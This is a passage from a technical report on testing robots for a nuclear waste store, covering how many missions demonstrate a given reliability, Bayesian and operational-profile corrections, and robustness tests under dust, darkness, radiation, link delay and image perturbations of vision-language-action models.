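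To demonstrate reliability R with confidence C, the tester chooses n so that a robot with reliability R or worse would pass with a probability of at most 1 − C:

Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C, and therefore n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For 95% reliability at 95% confidence, the right-hand side is 58.4, so the robot needs 59 clean missions. Jose (2023), writing for quality engineers, calls this the success run theorem. The number rises to 299 for 99% reliability and 2,995 for 99.9%, and each further nine requires about ten times as many missions. With one-hour rounds, 2,995 missions would take more than four months of continuous running.

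As a rule of thumb, n missions without a failure rule out failure rates above roughly 3/n. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robots, gives exact upper limits of 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50.

Here, "95% confidence" means that the test would reject an inadequate robot at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that a robot that passes has a 95% chance of being reliable enough. If a company submits 100 inadequate prototypes to the 59-mission test, up to five could pass on average, and all of those passes would be misleading. The calculation does not use any prior knowledge about the prototypes.

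### After a failure or an update

A single failure does not have to end the test if the tester has allowed for it. ASTM gives the condition for a plan that tolerates one failure in n missions:

n·Rⁿ⁻¹ − (n − 1)·Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C

If one failure is allowed, demonstrating 95% reliability at 95% confidence requires 93 missions, and demonstrating 99% requires 473. The drum-store robot succeeded in 98 of 100 rounds. With two failures, the same calculation gives a reliability of at least about 94% at 95% confidence, four points below the 98% estimate.

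The tester has to choose the plan in advance. Suppose someone plans 59 missions, sees one failure and then extends the test to 93. A robot with exactly 95% reliability now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 4.8% to 7.5%. This is above 5%, so the test no longer gives 95% confidence, although either plan would on its own.

Robots that barely meet a reliability requirement need the most testing to prove it. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an acceptance test for learned controllers whose suppliers keep the inner workings secret. It calculates that demonstrating 95% reliability at 90% confidence takes 45 test runs with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two. A controller that failed 100 times would need 2,275 runs to pass, which is an observed failure rate of 4.4%, compared with the permitted 5%.

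A software update raises a harder problem, because the clean missions were run on the old version. Retraining the rust detector on dim photographs might improve it in the dark but make it slightly worse under bright lamps, and the old results put no limit on how much worse. The strict approach is to restart the count after each update, but a robot that does one round a day and gets an update every month would then never reach 59 missions.

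One possible way round this is to extrapolate from the trend across versions. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted such trends to 51 months of data on how often human drivers took over from Waymo's self-driving cars. They found the method potentially valuable for planning tests, but in a longer paper the next year they argued against basing safety decisions on it. A downward trend is an average over many updates, and the latest update may be an exception.

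### Using earlier evidence cautiously

Bayesian methods can include evidence from before the test, such as design checks, simulations and the record of similar robots. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. The updated distribution gives the probability that the robot is reliable enough. Many people wrongly take "95% confidence" to mean this probability.

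When a test produces few or no failures, a Bayesian conclusion depends heavily on the prior's exact shape, and few assessors can justify a whole curve. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only a belief the assessor can defend, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is no higher than the design goal". The method then searches all the priors that fit this statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

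If the test has no failures, the least favourable prior has only two points. With probability θ the failure rate is exactly at the design goal ε, and with probability 1 − θ it is just above the highest acceptable rate p. After n clean missions, the confidence that the robot is acceptable is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Zhao and colleagues applied this to self-driving cars and asked how many miles without a fatality would show that the cars are as safe as human drivers. The classical test requires 275 million miles. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the cars are a hundred times safer than people needs 69 million, and one who is 10% sure needs 476 million.

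The numbers become more manageable for the drum store. Suppose the design goal is one failure in 200 missions, the contract permits one in 20, and no robot of this type could do better than one in 10,000 because a motor might always seize. The missions needed for 95% confidence are then:

| Method | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| Classical test | 59 | 93 |
| Cautious Bayesian, 90% sure beforehand | 17 | 137 |
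| Cautious Bayesian, 10% sure beforehand | 112 | 223 |

A strong prior reduces the number of missions required by 42 if nothing goes wrong, but a single failure more than cancels that reduction. After a failure, the least favourable prior is one in which any good robot is nearly perfect, failing once in 10,000 missions. Such a robot would be very unlikely to fail, so the failure is strong evidence that the robot is bad.

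An optimistic supplier could cut the test from 59 missions to 17 just by expressing confidence, because the two-point prior guards against a badly chosen curve but not against an inflated θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, later proved sound. They also point to simple safety subsystems that contain no learned components, which engineers can verify by conventional means. For the drum-store robot, a bumper switch that cuts the motors could justify a strong prior about hard collisions, but not about finding rust. The method also cannot support any claim stricter than the design goal, however long the test.

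Zhao and colleagues extend the method to updates by asking how sure the assessor is that the new version is no worse than the old one. If the assessor is certain, the old version's 69 million miles count in full. At 99% certainty, the new version needs about 19 million more miles. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what the first version needed, because the assessor starts from a much weaker belief. The assessor was 90% sure that the first version met a very strict goal, but is only 80% sure that the second is at least as good as the first. The same calculation applies to moving an unchanged robot to a new site.

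### Testing learned robot policies

A policy is the part of the software that chooses a robot's movements, and in much current research it is learned. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) distinguishes the capability of such policies from their reliability. A demonstration can show that a robot can do a task, but in deployment it faces more varied situations, and small errors compound.

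Researchers often test a policy only ten times per task. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) estimates the range of true success rates compatible with such a test, using the Wilson interval, which works better than the textbook margin of error for small samples and extreme results. For ten successes in ten trials, the range is 72% to 100%, and for five successes it is 24% to 76%. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, also uses ten trials per task but treats the result for each task as a coarse indicator. It recommends at least 100 trials for conclusions about a single task, which reduces the margin of error from about 30 percentage points to 10 when the success rate is near 50%.

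Comparing two policies takes even more trials. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials of each policy, with the usual error limits. A buyer who chooses between two robots after 20 trials each may well pick the worse one.

Several methods can reduce the number of real trials needed. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduces a sequential test, in which the tester checks the results after each trial and stops once the evidence is strong enough. Unlike extending a failed 59-mission test, this is valid because the statistics account for the repeated checks from the start. *Physical AI* reports savings of up to 32% for a test of this kind. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) aims to supplement a small number of real trials with simulated ones while keeping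 the statistical guarantee.

Testers can also score progress instead of only success or failure. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, describes a comparison that needed 80 trials with pass-or-fail scores but only 18 with a continuous score. This is a large gain for research, but a progress score could mislead the operators of a waste store. A robot that photographs 199 of 200 drums scores 99.5% even if the one it missed is the one that leaks.

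All these numbers are valid only if the trials are independent, but real robot trials often share a setup, an operator or a battery charge. The drum-store robot takes 200 photographs in a round, but one smear on the lens could spoil them all, so the round is closer to one trial than to 200. Similarly, 59 rounds past the same drums provide little evidence about new drums. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* makes this point about claims involving unseen objects, for which the number of objects matters, not the number of trials. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) adapts the cautious Bayesian method to test runs that may depend on each other.

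A test report should also state whether the robot was allowed to retry. *LEAF* (2026) tested robots controlled by general-purpose AI models on 40 tasks with three variants each. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the robot succeeded in 50.0% of cases on the first attempt and 86.7% within three attempts. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 47.5% and 82.5%, which were not significantly different from Astra's. But in 34 of the 40 tasks, the testers reset the scene before each retry. That isn't possible in a waste store after a robot has knocked something over, so the first-attempt figure is the safer guide there.

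### The operational profile

The operational profile is the set of probabilities of different conditions in actual use. If the test has a different mix of conditions, its raw result will be wrong for actual use, no matter how many missions the test includes.

O'Brien, Goble and colleagues (2019), in *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks*, show how to correct for this. They divide the possible conditions into regions, measure the success rate in each region and then weight each rate by how often the region will occur in use:

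reliability in use ≈ Σ (probability of region in use × success rate in region)

Suppose engineers have improved the drum-store robot since its first 100 rounds. In separate tests under each condition, it now fails in 0.1% of missions in clear air, 2% in dusty air and 20% in the dark. Most of the acceptance test took place in clear air, but the store is often dusty and sometimes dark.

| Condition | Failures per mission | Share of test | Contribution in test | Share of real use | Contribution in real use |
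|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.001 | 90% | 0.0009 | 50% | 0.0005 |
| Dusty | 0.02 | 8% | 0.0016 | 40% | 0.0080 |
| Dark | 0.20 | 2% | 0.0040 | 10% | 0.0200 |
| Total | | | 0.0065 | | 0.0285 |

The robot fails more than four times as often in the store as in the test, although the robot is the same. Its reliability is 99.35% under the test mix and 97.15% under the real mix, so it would meet a 99% requirement only under the test mix. Darkness accounts for 70% of the real failures, so better lamps might prevent more failures than improvements to the robot would.

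The correction is only as accurate as the failure rate for each condition, and the worst conditions often have the fewest tests. If the figure for darkness came from two failures in ten missions, the 95% interval runs from 6% to 51%. The total for the store could then be anywhere from 0.0145 to 0.0595 failures per mission, even if the other rates are exact. A 299-mission test under the original mix would include only about six dark missions. Completing all six would demonstrate a reliability of just 61% in the dark at 95% confidence. It is therefore better to run more dark missions than the profile requires and correct for the extra missions afterwards.

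O'Brien and colleagues tried their method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting a moving obstacle. They ran 100,000 scenarios with evenly spread goals, obstacle speeds and start times, and divided them into 1,000 regions. They then predicted how the robot would do under four other mixes of scenarios, including one in which all the goals lay in the far part of the range, which was more dangerous. When they ran another 100,000 simulations for each mix, all the predictions were within 2 percentage points of the results.

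They also separated task failures, in which the robot did not finish but did no harm, from harmful failures, in which it broke a safety constraint, whether or not it finished. In the original test, the robot succeeded in 90.35% of scenarios, with task failures in 4.18% and harmful failures in 5.47%. Task failures occurred only with very slow obstacles, because the robot waited for them to pass and ran out of time. Harmful failures occurred only when the goal was at least 38.47 inches away.

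A single failure rate would not have shown this pattern or the simple fix it suggested. O'Brien and colleagues limited the goal that the network received to just under that distance, which made the robot more patient. Harmful failures fell to 0.007%, and success rose to 95.19%.

The method's requirements would be hard to meet in a real waste store. The assessor must know the operational profile, describe every relevant condition in numbers, and have at least one test in each region. Obstacle speed is easy to describe this way, but the look of a rusty drum is not. The number of regions also grows quickly with each added condition, so ten levels each of dust, light, humidity and radiation make 10,000 regions. Reweighting the results cannot account for a condition that never appeared in the test.

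GS and colleagues merge failures into one measure instead of separating them. A run counts as a failure if the robot misses its goal or exceeds a safety budget, so a robot cannot earn a good safety score by giving up early. In one of their simulated tasks, a controller reached the goal in all 10,000 runs but exceeded the safety budget in 10.6% of them, and was rejected under the merged measure. A single measure is convenient for deciding whether to accept a robot, but the assessor of a waste store still needs the two failure rates separately, because a missed photograph and a punctured drum have very different consequences.

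### Failure rates in the field

The classic field figures come from Jennifer Carlson and Robin Murphy's 2005 review, *How UGVs Physically Fail in the Field*, which combined ten studies of 15 models of ground robot in search-and-rescue and military use. One study covered the response at the World Trade Center, another followed 13 robots in regular use over two years, and the other eight were military field tests. The mean time between failures was between 6 and 20 hours. If failures occur at a constant rate, a robot has an 85% to 95% chance of completing a one-hour mission, but only a 26% to 67% chance of completing an eight-hour shift. The robots are now two decades old, so these figures are not a forecast for current machines.

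Newer accounts of robots on nuclear sites can be encouraging without giving a failure rate. Lennox's team built a tracked robot called Lyra to survey a tunnel 100 metres long and one metre high at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland. Lyra took about a year to develop and test, then worked in the tunnel for about two weeks, with interruptions. Lennox, who often drove it, knew that it could block the tunnel for years if it got stuck. It didn't get stuck, and the mission saved an estimated 2,250 hours of higher-risk work by people. Statistically, though, one successful mission demonstrates a reliability of only 5% at 95% confidence. The justification for sending Lyra in had to come from the year of development and testing.

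The laboratory study *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) records failures in more detail. It covers 51 minutes in which a robot practised handling cubes without a person resetting the scene after each attempt. Under one of two rules for deciding what to try next, the robot succeeded in 79% of attempts and 1.20 times per minute, which implies a failure about every three minutes. Most of these failures only caused delay, but occasionally the robot knocked a cube out of reach and a person had to step in, once for 130 seconds. The MTBF depends greatly on which of these events count as failures. In a sealed cell where nobody can step in, a cube knocked out of reach would end the mission. According to the study, its confidence intervals are optimistic because they treat the attempts as independent.

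Field logs need to record the type of each failure as well as the number of failures. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that decides whether to let a self-driving car proceed or to intervene. The monitor can fail by braking for no reason or by missing a real danger. If the log records only that a failure occurred, the assessor has to guess how many failures were of each type, and Salako and Muhammad prove that even guesses meant to be conservative can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

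Their example log also records the software version and the conditions for every decision. A drum-store robot could record the same for each round, along with the hours run, the dose received and any human help. The store's operators could then recalculate the robot's reliability whenever the air got dustier, and they would know which missions still count towards the estimate after a software update.

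## Measuring robustness under degraded sensing

The operational-profile calculation gave the drum-store robot one failure rate for dusty air, 2% of missions. But dust ranges from a faint haze to a cloud that hides the next drum, so this rate is an average over the densities that happened to occur in the tests. A robustness test varies the density to find out how much dust the robot can work in.

### Finding the limit

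In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) consider it generally impractical to measure an AI system's overall robustness, but feasible to measure its resistance to precisely defined conditions. Their example is a driverless regional train, which has to cope with fog and heavy rain. A vehicle in a factory hall does not face these conditions, so it needs a different test.

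The tester starts with a disturbance that occurs where the robot will work, a range of severity, and the lowest performance the buyer will accept. The tester then raises the severity in steps and records the severity at which performance falls below that minimum.

Suppose a tester releases harmless dust in a mock-up of the drum store and measures it by visibility, the distance at which a dark target fades into the background. The buyer wants the detector to find at least 80 of every 100 rusty drums. (The numbers are invented.)

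| Visibility | Rusty drums found, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Clear air | 90 |
| 20 m | 88 |
| 10 m | 84 |
| 5 m | 71 |
| 2.5 m | 35 |

A straight line between the results at 10 and 5 metres crosses the performance floor at about 8.5 metres. The store's operators can compare this figure with a dust reading before they send the robot in, which they could not do if the tester had labelled the dust "mild", "medium" and "strong".

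The limit is a rough estimate. Finding 84 of 100 drums is compatible with a true detection rate between 76% and 90%, so the rate may already be below the floor at 10 metres. It makes sense to run most trials near the point where the rate appears to fall below the floor, since testing a few more drums in clear air would not change the conclusion.

Schnitzer and colleagues also warn that thresholds for a single component can create false confidence in the whole system. A detector that finds 84 of 100 rusty drums is of little use if the lidar can no longer locate the robot and the pictures are filed under the wrong drum numbers. The test therefore also needs a threshold for localisation, such as a maximum error of half a metre. The robot's limit is the lowest dust density at which any component fails to meet its threshold.

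### Local robustness and formal verification

Wang and colleagues explain that research on image recognition distinguishes adversarial robustness, which concerns inputs crafted to cause an error, from corruption robustness, which concerns unintended changes such as blur, bad weather or a distorted signal.

Most work on adversarial robustness uses a local definition. A classifier f is locally robust at an image x if its output stays correct for every image x′ within a distance ε:

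f(x′) = f(x) for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where f(x) is the correct answer

In one common measure of distance, ε is the largest change allowed in any pixel. If ε is 2 levels on the usual 0–255 brightness scale, each pixel can take up to five values. A photograph of a million pixels then has up to 5^1,000,000 neighbours, too many to test one by one.

Formal verification covers every image in a set at once by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. For example, a toy detector might compute 2a − b from two pixels and report rust if the result exceeds 0.3. In the photograph, a is 0.5 and b is 0.3, and each may change by up to 0.1. The lowest possible result is 2 × 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.4, so the detector reports rust for every image in the set.

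A real network chains together millions of such sums, and the ranges tend to widen from layer to layer until they include both answers. The verifier then cannot prove that the network is robust, even if no harmful image exists. Verification therefore gives a lower bound on robustness, while an attack that finds a harmful image gives an upper bound. If a verifier proves that ε = 1 is safe and an attack succeeds at ε = 4, the true limit lies between the two. These bounds apply to a single photograph, so a photograph of the next drum needs a new proof.

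### Why a proof for small changes does not cover dust

Dust changes an image far more than a typical ε allows. A standard formula for haze gives the brightness of a pixel as tJ + (1 − t)A, where J is its brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the lit dust, and t is the share of light that gets through. If a dark rust patch has J = 60, the dust has A = 200 and 80% of the light gets through, the patch appears at 88. Dust that a person might barely notice has therefore changed the patch by 28 levels, which is 14 times the ε in the example.

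Engineers could instead verify the detector for every value of t from 0.8 to 1. This proof would be more useful, but it would hold only for dust that fits the formula. Real dust drifts through the lamp beam in clumps and settles on the lens.

In a corruption test, the tester photographs drums in real dust, or adds artificial dust to clean pictures, and counts the detector's errors. The test can include image damage that nobody knows how to write as a formula, but it proves nothing about images outside the sample. Good results at visibilities of 20 and 10 metres suggest that the detector also works at 15 metres, because performance usually declines smoothly, but they give no assurance about 5 metres.

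The two methods therefore suit different parts of a robot. Verification is practical for a small network with a few numerical inputs, such as a collision-avoidance controller. Corruption tests are usually more relevant for a camera in a waste store, where dust is a more likely problem than a deliberate attack.

### Dust, smoke and darkness

When a lidar pulse hits a dust particle, some of the light returns early and creates a false point in mid-air. The rest of the pulse comes back weaker, so distant walls can disappear from the scan. Smoke and fog have similar effects.

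Drones make this worse because their propellers stir up dust. This dust was a serious problem for Team Explorer in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest in which robots explored tunnels, caves and urban underground sites. Ebadi, Bernreiter and colleagues (2022) describe the team's simple remedy in *Present and Future of SLAM in Extreme Underground Environments*. The software ignored everything within 3 metres if the lidar picked up enough features farther away.

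The filter worked while the dust formed a ring around the drone and the walls beyond the ring stayed visible. If the drone did not get out in time, the dust eventually covered it from all sides and localisation failed catastrophically. A test that stopped at moderate dust would have shown little loss of performance and would not have revealed this sudden failure, so tests should continue past the severity at which the robot fails.

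Dust and smoke reduce contrast in camera images. A brighter lamp may not help, because it also lights the particles nearest the lens, as headlights do in fog. *Robotic teleoperation in hazardous environments* (2026), a review of remotely operated robots, describes the dismantling of a nuclear cooling tower in which fog, vibration from the wind and delayed video hampered the operators. Engineers replaced the video with a 3D model of the scene built from lidar data.

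In darkness, a camera needs either a longer exposure, which blurs the picture when the robot moves, or more amplification, which adds noise. A lamp on the robot creates reflections and shadows that move with the robot, and the software can mistake them for features of the scene. Team MARBLE, also in the Subterranean Challenge, tried camera-based localisation but found it often unstable for this reason, especially on hour-long runs, and switched to lidar.

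Mascarich, Wilson and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robotically Supported Decommissioning of Nuclear Sites*, had more success with flashing LEDs synchronised to the cameras. Their drone mapped a dark, dusty road tunnel at night in real time. This demonstration in one tunnel does not show how much dust or darkness would make the method fail.

### Featureless surfaces

Localisation can fail even when every sensor is working. To estimate the robot's movement, lidar software shifts each new scan until it best fits the previous one. In a long, smooth tunnel, sliding the scan sideways makes the fit worse, but sliding it along the tunnel changes almost nothing, so the software cannot determine how far the robot has moved forward.

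The software can still detect the problem from how sharply the error of the fit curves upward around its minimum. The sharper the curve in a given direction, the more firmly the data fix the position in that direction. These curvatures are the eigenvalues of a matrix called the Hessian. Team CERBERUS, which won the final of the Subterranean Challenge, compared them with a threshold. If one was too low, the software skipped the lidar step and kept the estimate from another source, such as a camera combined with inertial sensors.

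Small errors also add up over distance. Ebadi and colleagues report drift of 0.1% to 0.5% of the distance travelled for modern lidar-based systems. If a round of the drum store were 200 metres long, a robot with 0.5% drift could be a metre off by the end, which is enough to mistake one drum for its neighbour. Robots usually correct the whole path when they recognise a place they have visited before, but rows of identical drums make false matches likely.

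Featureless ground probably caused the crash that ended the flights of Ingenuity, NASA's Mars helicopter. Ingenuity estimated its speed by tracking pebbles and other surface features with a downward-facing camera, a method its designers intended for flat, well-textured terrain. On 18 January 2024 it made a short flight, its 72nd, to a height of 12 metres above steep and nearly featureless sand ripples. According to NASA's investigation, published that December, the navigation software ran short of features to track about 20 seconds after take-off. The helicopter most likely landed with too much sideways speed, struck the slope of a ripple and tipped so sharply that its rotor blades snapped. Although the 71 earlier flights were good evidence that Ingenuity could fly on Mars, they were weak evidence about how it would navigate over sand.

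### Radiation and bit errors

Radiation wears out electronics and can also corrupt data while the robot is still running. A particle that hits a camera chip can leave a bright speck in the image, and at high dose rates the specks may cover much of the picture. Mascarich and colleagues noted in 2017 that researchers had demonstrated the effects on two common types of camera chip but had not yet comprehensively studied many other robot sensors.

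Radiation can also flip bits in a robot's computer, changing a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. *CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined how many of these errors an AI agent can tolerate, mainly by testing an agent that plays Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make tools. A language model planned the agent's subtasks, and a smaller network chose each movement. The researchers injected random bit errors into the calculations and repeated each trial at least 100 times.

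The planner and controller networks both tolerated error rates up to about one bit in ten million well. At higher rates, up to one in a thousand, the planner was much more fragile. Xie and colleagues trace this to a few unusually large values inside the language model. A later step rescales all the values together, so an error in a large one can distort the rest. The researchers added a circuit that detects and clears abnormally large results.

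These error rates do not apply directly to a radioactive area. The study examined errors caused by running chips at low voltage to save energy, and it assumed that error-correcting memory would protect stored data. Radiation can also corrupt stored network weights, and without error-correcting memory, the error would affect every later calculation until someone reloads the weights. The game also lets the agent make a new plan if a subtask is unfinished after 600 steps, whereas a robot arm in a glovebox may get only one attempt.

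### Delay on the link

A remotely controlled robot's sensor data must reach the operator in time. *Robotic teleoperation in hazardous environments* reports that round-trip delays of about 300 milliseconds worsened steering in driving experiments, and that delays above 700 milliseconds can make remote operation nearly infeasible. When the response is delayed, the operator turns, sees no effect, turns further, and then has to correct the oversteer. In one study of a ground vehicle, delays near 900 milliseconds caused severe swerving of this kind.

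The tolerable delay depends on the robot's speed. At half a metre per second, a robot travels 35 centimetres during a 700-millisecond delay, which could be the whole gap between it and a drum. At a tenth of that speed, it travels 3.5 centimetres. A requirement for the link should therefore state the robot's speed as well as the delay. It should also cover lost data and variation in the delay, since an operator can adapt to a constant delay more easily than to a changing one.

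The display also affects performance under delay. One interface that overlaid the predicted view on the delayed video reduced task times by up to 26%. Robustness to delay therefore depends on the robot, the interface and the operator together, and testing a robot operated only by its designers may overstate its robustness.

### Localisation tests underground

The Subterranean Challenge is among the largest field tests of robots under degraded sensing. According to *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022), it lasted three years, cost $82 million and attracted more than 300 competitors in 20 teams. The robots had to find objects such as mannequins, phones and backpacks, and a report counted only if it placed the object within 5 metres of its true position. Each team had less than an hour, one human supervisor and a poor communication link.

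The best teams were much more accurate than the minimum requirement. In the final, four walking robots from Team CERBERUS covered 1.75 kilometres, with average position errors from 0.23 to 1.29 metres. Ebadi and colleagues, many of whom competed, think underground localisation can reasonably be called solved, but only with enough caveats about the environment, the sensors, the computing power and how carefully engineers tune the software. Falls and collisions remained a common cause of failure.

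A contest shows whether a robot copes with a particular course, but not which condition caused its errors. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *SubT-MRS Dataset*, made it possible to separate the effects of different conditions. They combined recordings from the contest with later ones, more than 500 hours in all, and invited other researchers to run their localisation software on a selection, so everyone used the same recordings of smoke and darkness. The table gives position errors for the four successful entries that used cameras and inertial sensors.

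| Condition | Average error of the four entries | Error of the best entry |
|---|---|---|
| Flashing light | 1.3 m | 0.44 m |
| Overexposure | 1.5 m | 0.50 m |
| Low light, first recording | 2.2 m | 1.02 m |
| Low light, second recording | 3.2 m | 1.13 m |
| Smoke-filled room | 5.0 m | 0.15 m |
| Outdoors at night | 7.8 m | 0.83 m |

Smoke was the second-worst condition on average but the easiest for the best entry, so "robustness to smoke" depends heavily on the software. The best entry in smoke was a learned method from a Samsung team. Its result shows that the smoky images contained enough information to localise the robot, but the method needed 183 seconds for each iteration, which is too long for a moving robot to wait for its position.

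Average position error can also hide a dangerous fault. A brief jump in the estimate barely changes the average over a long run, but it can make a drone crash. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a score based on velocity. For a given tolerance, precision P is the share of velocity estimates that are accurate enough, and recall R is the share of the whole run that accurate estimates cover. The two combine as

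F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

and the final score is the area under the curve of F₁ across all tolerances. If 90% of the estimates are accurate and the software runs to the end, F₁ is 0.9. If it stops halfway, R drops to 0.45 and F₁ to 0.6. The choice of measure affected the ranking: an entry based on ORB-SLAM3, a well-known camera method, came last of the four by position error but second by the velocity score for position.

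### Sensors that fail together

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors and gives more weight to the more precise ones. Suppose the lidar places the drum-store robot 10.0 metres along the aisle, with a typical error of 0.1 metres, and the wheel counts place it at 10.4 metres, with a typical error of 0.2 metres. A standard method weights each estimate by one over the square of its typical error, so the weights are 100 and 25. This gives a combined estimate of 10.08 metres with a typical error of 0.09 metres, slightly better than the lidar alone.

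Now suppose dust shifts the lidar estimate to 12.0 metres, but the software still assumes an error of 0.1 metres. The combined estimate becomes 11.68 metres, which is much less accurate than the wheel counts alone. A consistency check could prevent this, because the gap between the two estimates is seven times what their stated errors would explain. Most of the Subterranean Challenge teams that Ebadi and colleagues studied kept their position estimators separate for this reason. Doing so reduced accuracy somewhat but let the software check each estimator and drop it if necessary.

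Extra sensors help less if the same event makes several of them fail, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Suppose the lidar and the camera each fail in 5% of rounds. If the failures were independent, both would fail in 0.25% of rounds. But if 4% of rounds have a dust cloud that blinds both, both fail in at least 4% of rounds, which is at least 16 times as often. Team CERBERUS's fusion software relied on the assumption that each condition affects only some of the sensors. A second lidar would help the drum-store robot if the first one broke, but would help little in dust.

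Results from the SubT-MRS contest suggest that combined conditions are hard even for specialists. Five lidar entries and four camera entries placed, but no entry met the criteria in the sensor-fusion track. Lidar entries had an average error of 0.84 metres in real environments with few geometric features, and 1.61 metres in environments that were difficult for both lidar and cameras, such as a long, dim corridor.

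Radar is a promising fallback because its waves are long enough to pass through dust and fog. But according to Ebadi and colleagues, it is less established for localisation than other sensors, partly because radar data are hard to model and match. In *Millimeter-wave Foresight Sensing for Safety and Resilience in Autonomous Operations*, Mitchell, Blanche and colleagues (2022) propose using radar to guide a robot back to a safe position when its main sensors fail in fog, mist or smoke. In their range test, a stationary robot in a laboratory had to distinguish a person from an aluminium sheet up to 4 metres away. That ability is useful, but the test does not show that the robot could find its way out of smoke.

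Testing for common-cause failures requires degrading several sensors at once, not just switching them off one at a time. Some SubT-MRS recordings have alternating gaps in the lidar and camera data, which test whether the software can switch from one to the other. Dust is harder to handle because it can affect both sensors at once while they keep delivering data that look plausible. In testing, the drum-store robot should therefore carry all its sensors through the same dust cloud.

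### Perturbation tests of vision-language-action models

Much recent work on robot robustness concerns vision-language-action models. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a plate. Many models now succeed in more than 95% of attempts under normal conditions.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed one condition at a time, including the camera's position, the lighting and the noise in the images. The success rate of one model, OpenVLA-OFT, fell from 97% to 56% when the camera moved and to 76% with noisy images. Another model, UniVLA, fell from 95% to 2% when the camera moved and to 21% with noisy images. The camera result matters outside the laboratory because a robot that bumps into a drum can easily bend a camera mount.

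Later models have not consistently solved the camera problem. The table compares Fei and colleagues' results with those of three 2026 papers: *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads*, *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* and *ΔWAM*.

| Model | Source | Success with camera moved | Success with lighting changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Fei and colleagues | 56.4% | 88.7% |
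| OpenVLA-OFT, retrained on varied scenes | Fei and colleagues | 92.8% | 94.9% |
| MCF-Proto | *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* | 69.7% | 98.3% |
| w²VLA | *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* | 9.8% | 87.0% |
| ΔWAM | *ΔWAM* | 60.9% | 86.8% |

More varied training data is the most effective remedy in the table. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful demonstrations with varied scenes. Collecting that many is easy in a simulator, but the nuclear industry would struggle to do it in a waste store.

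*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to raising severity until performance falls below a minimum. It tested seven models against 22 disturbances, each at three severities, in a total of 93,800 runs. The models' average success rates ranged from 79% to 97% without disturbances and from 40% to 63% with them. Covering part of the image reduced success the most, followed by false readings of the gripper's position. Motion blur affected some models much more than others. The figures below are success rates as a share of each model's undisturbed rate.

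| Model | Blur of 5 pixels | Blur of 9 pixels | Blur of 15 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 60.5% | 28.6% | 2.2% |
| π0.5 | 67.0% | 35.6% | 0.5% |
| TBD-VLA | about 68% | about 68% | about 68% |

If the minimum acceptable success rate is half the undisturbed rate, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 fall below it at a blur of between 5 and 9 pixels. TBD-VLA's success rate falls by a third at the mildest blur and barely changes at the stronger ones, so its limit lies beyond the tested range. Averaging over the three severities would hide this difference. The overall scores also weight every disturbance equally, so a buyer would need to reweight them by the operational profile.

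When each movement came five control steps late, every model kept only 16% to 45% of its undisturbed success. The models seem to face a problem similar to that of remote operators, since they too act on a scene that has already changed.

A model can score well on robustness because it ignores the input being degraded. Fei and colleagues found that rewording the instructions did OpenVLA-OFT relatively little harm. When they removed the instructions altogether, its success in one group of tasks hardly changed, so the model had been largely ignoring them. Similarly, a robot that repeats a memorised movement would be unaffected by dust but would fail if someone moved the drum. Testing with blank input can reveal this. When the researchers blacked out all the cameras, success fell to nearly zero, so the models did depend on the images. When they blacked out only the external camera and left the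 wrist camera on, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts.

Fei and colleagues tested pairs of disturbances on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials for each pair, and consistently found lower success rates than independent effects would produce. Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of attempts normally, 60% in dust and 45% in the dark. Dust reduces its success rate to two-thirds of normal and darkness to half, so if the effects were independent, it would succeed in 90% × ⅔ × ½ = 30% of attempts in dusty darkness. Because the real rate may be lower, a supplier who tests dust and darkness separately should not assume that the robot can handle both at once.

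### Whether synthetic damage predicts the field

Nearly all these disturbances are synthetic, which makes them easy to produce and repeat. Their value for testing robots meant for a waste store depends on whether a robot that performs well with artificial noise also performs well in real dust.

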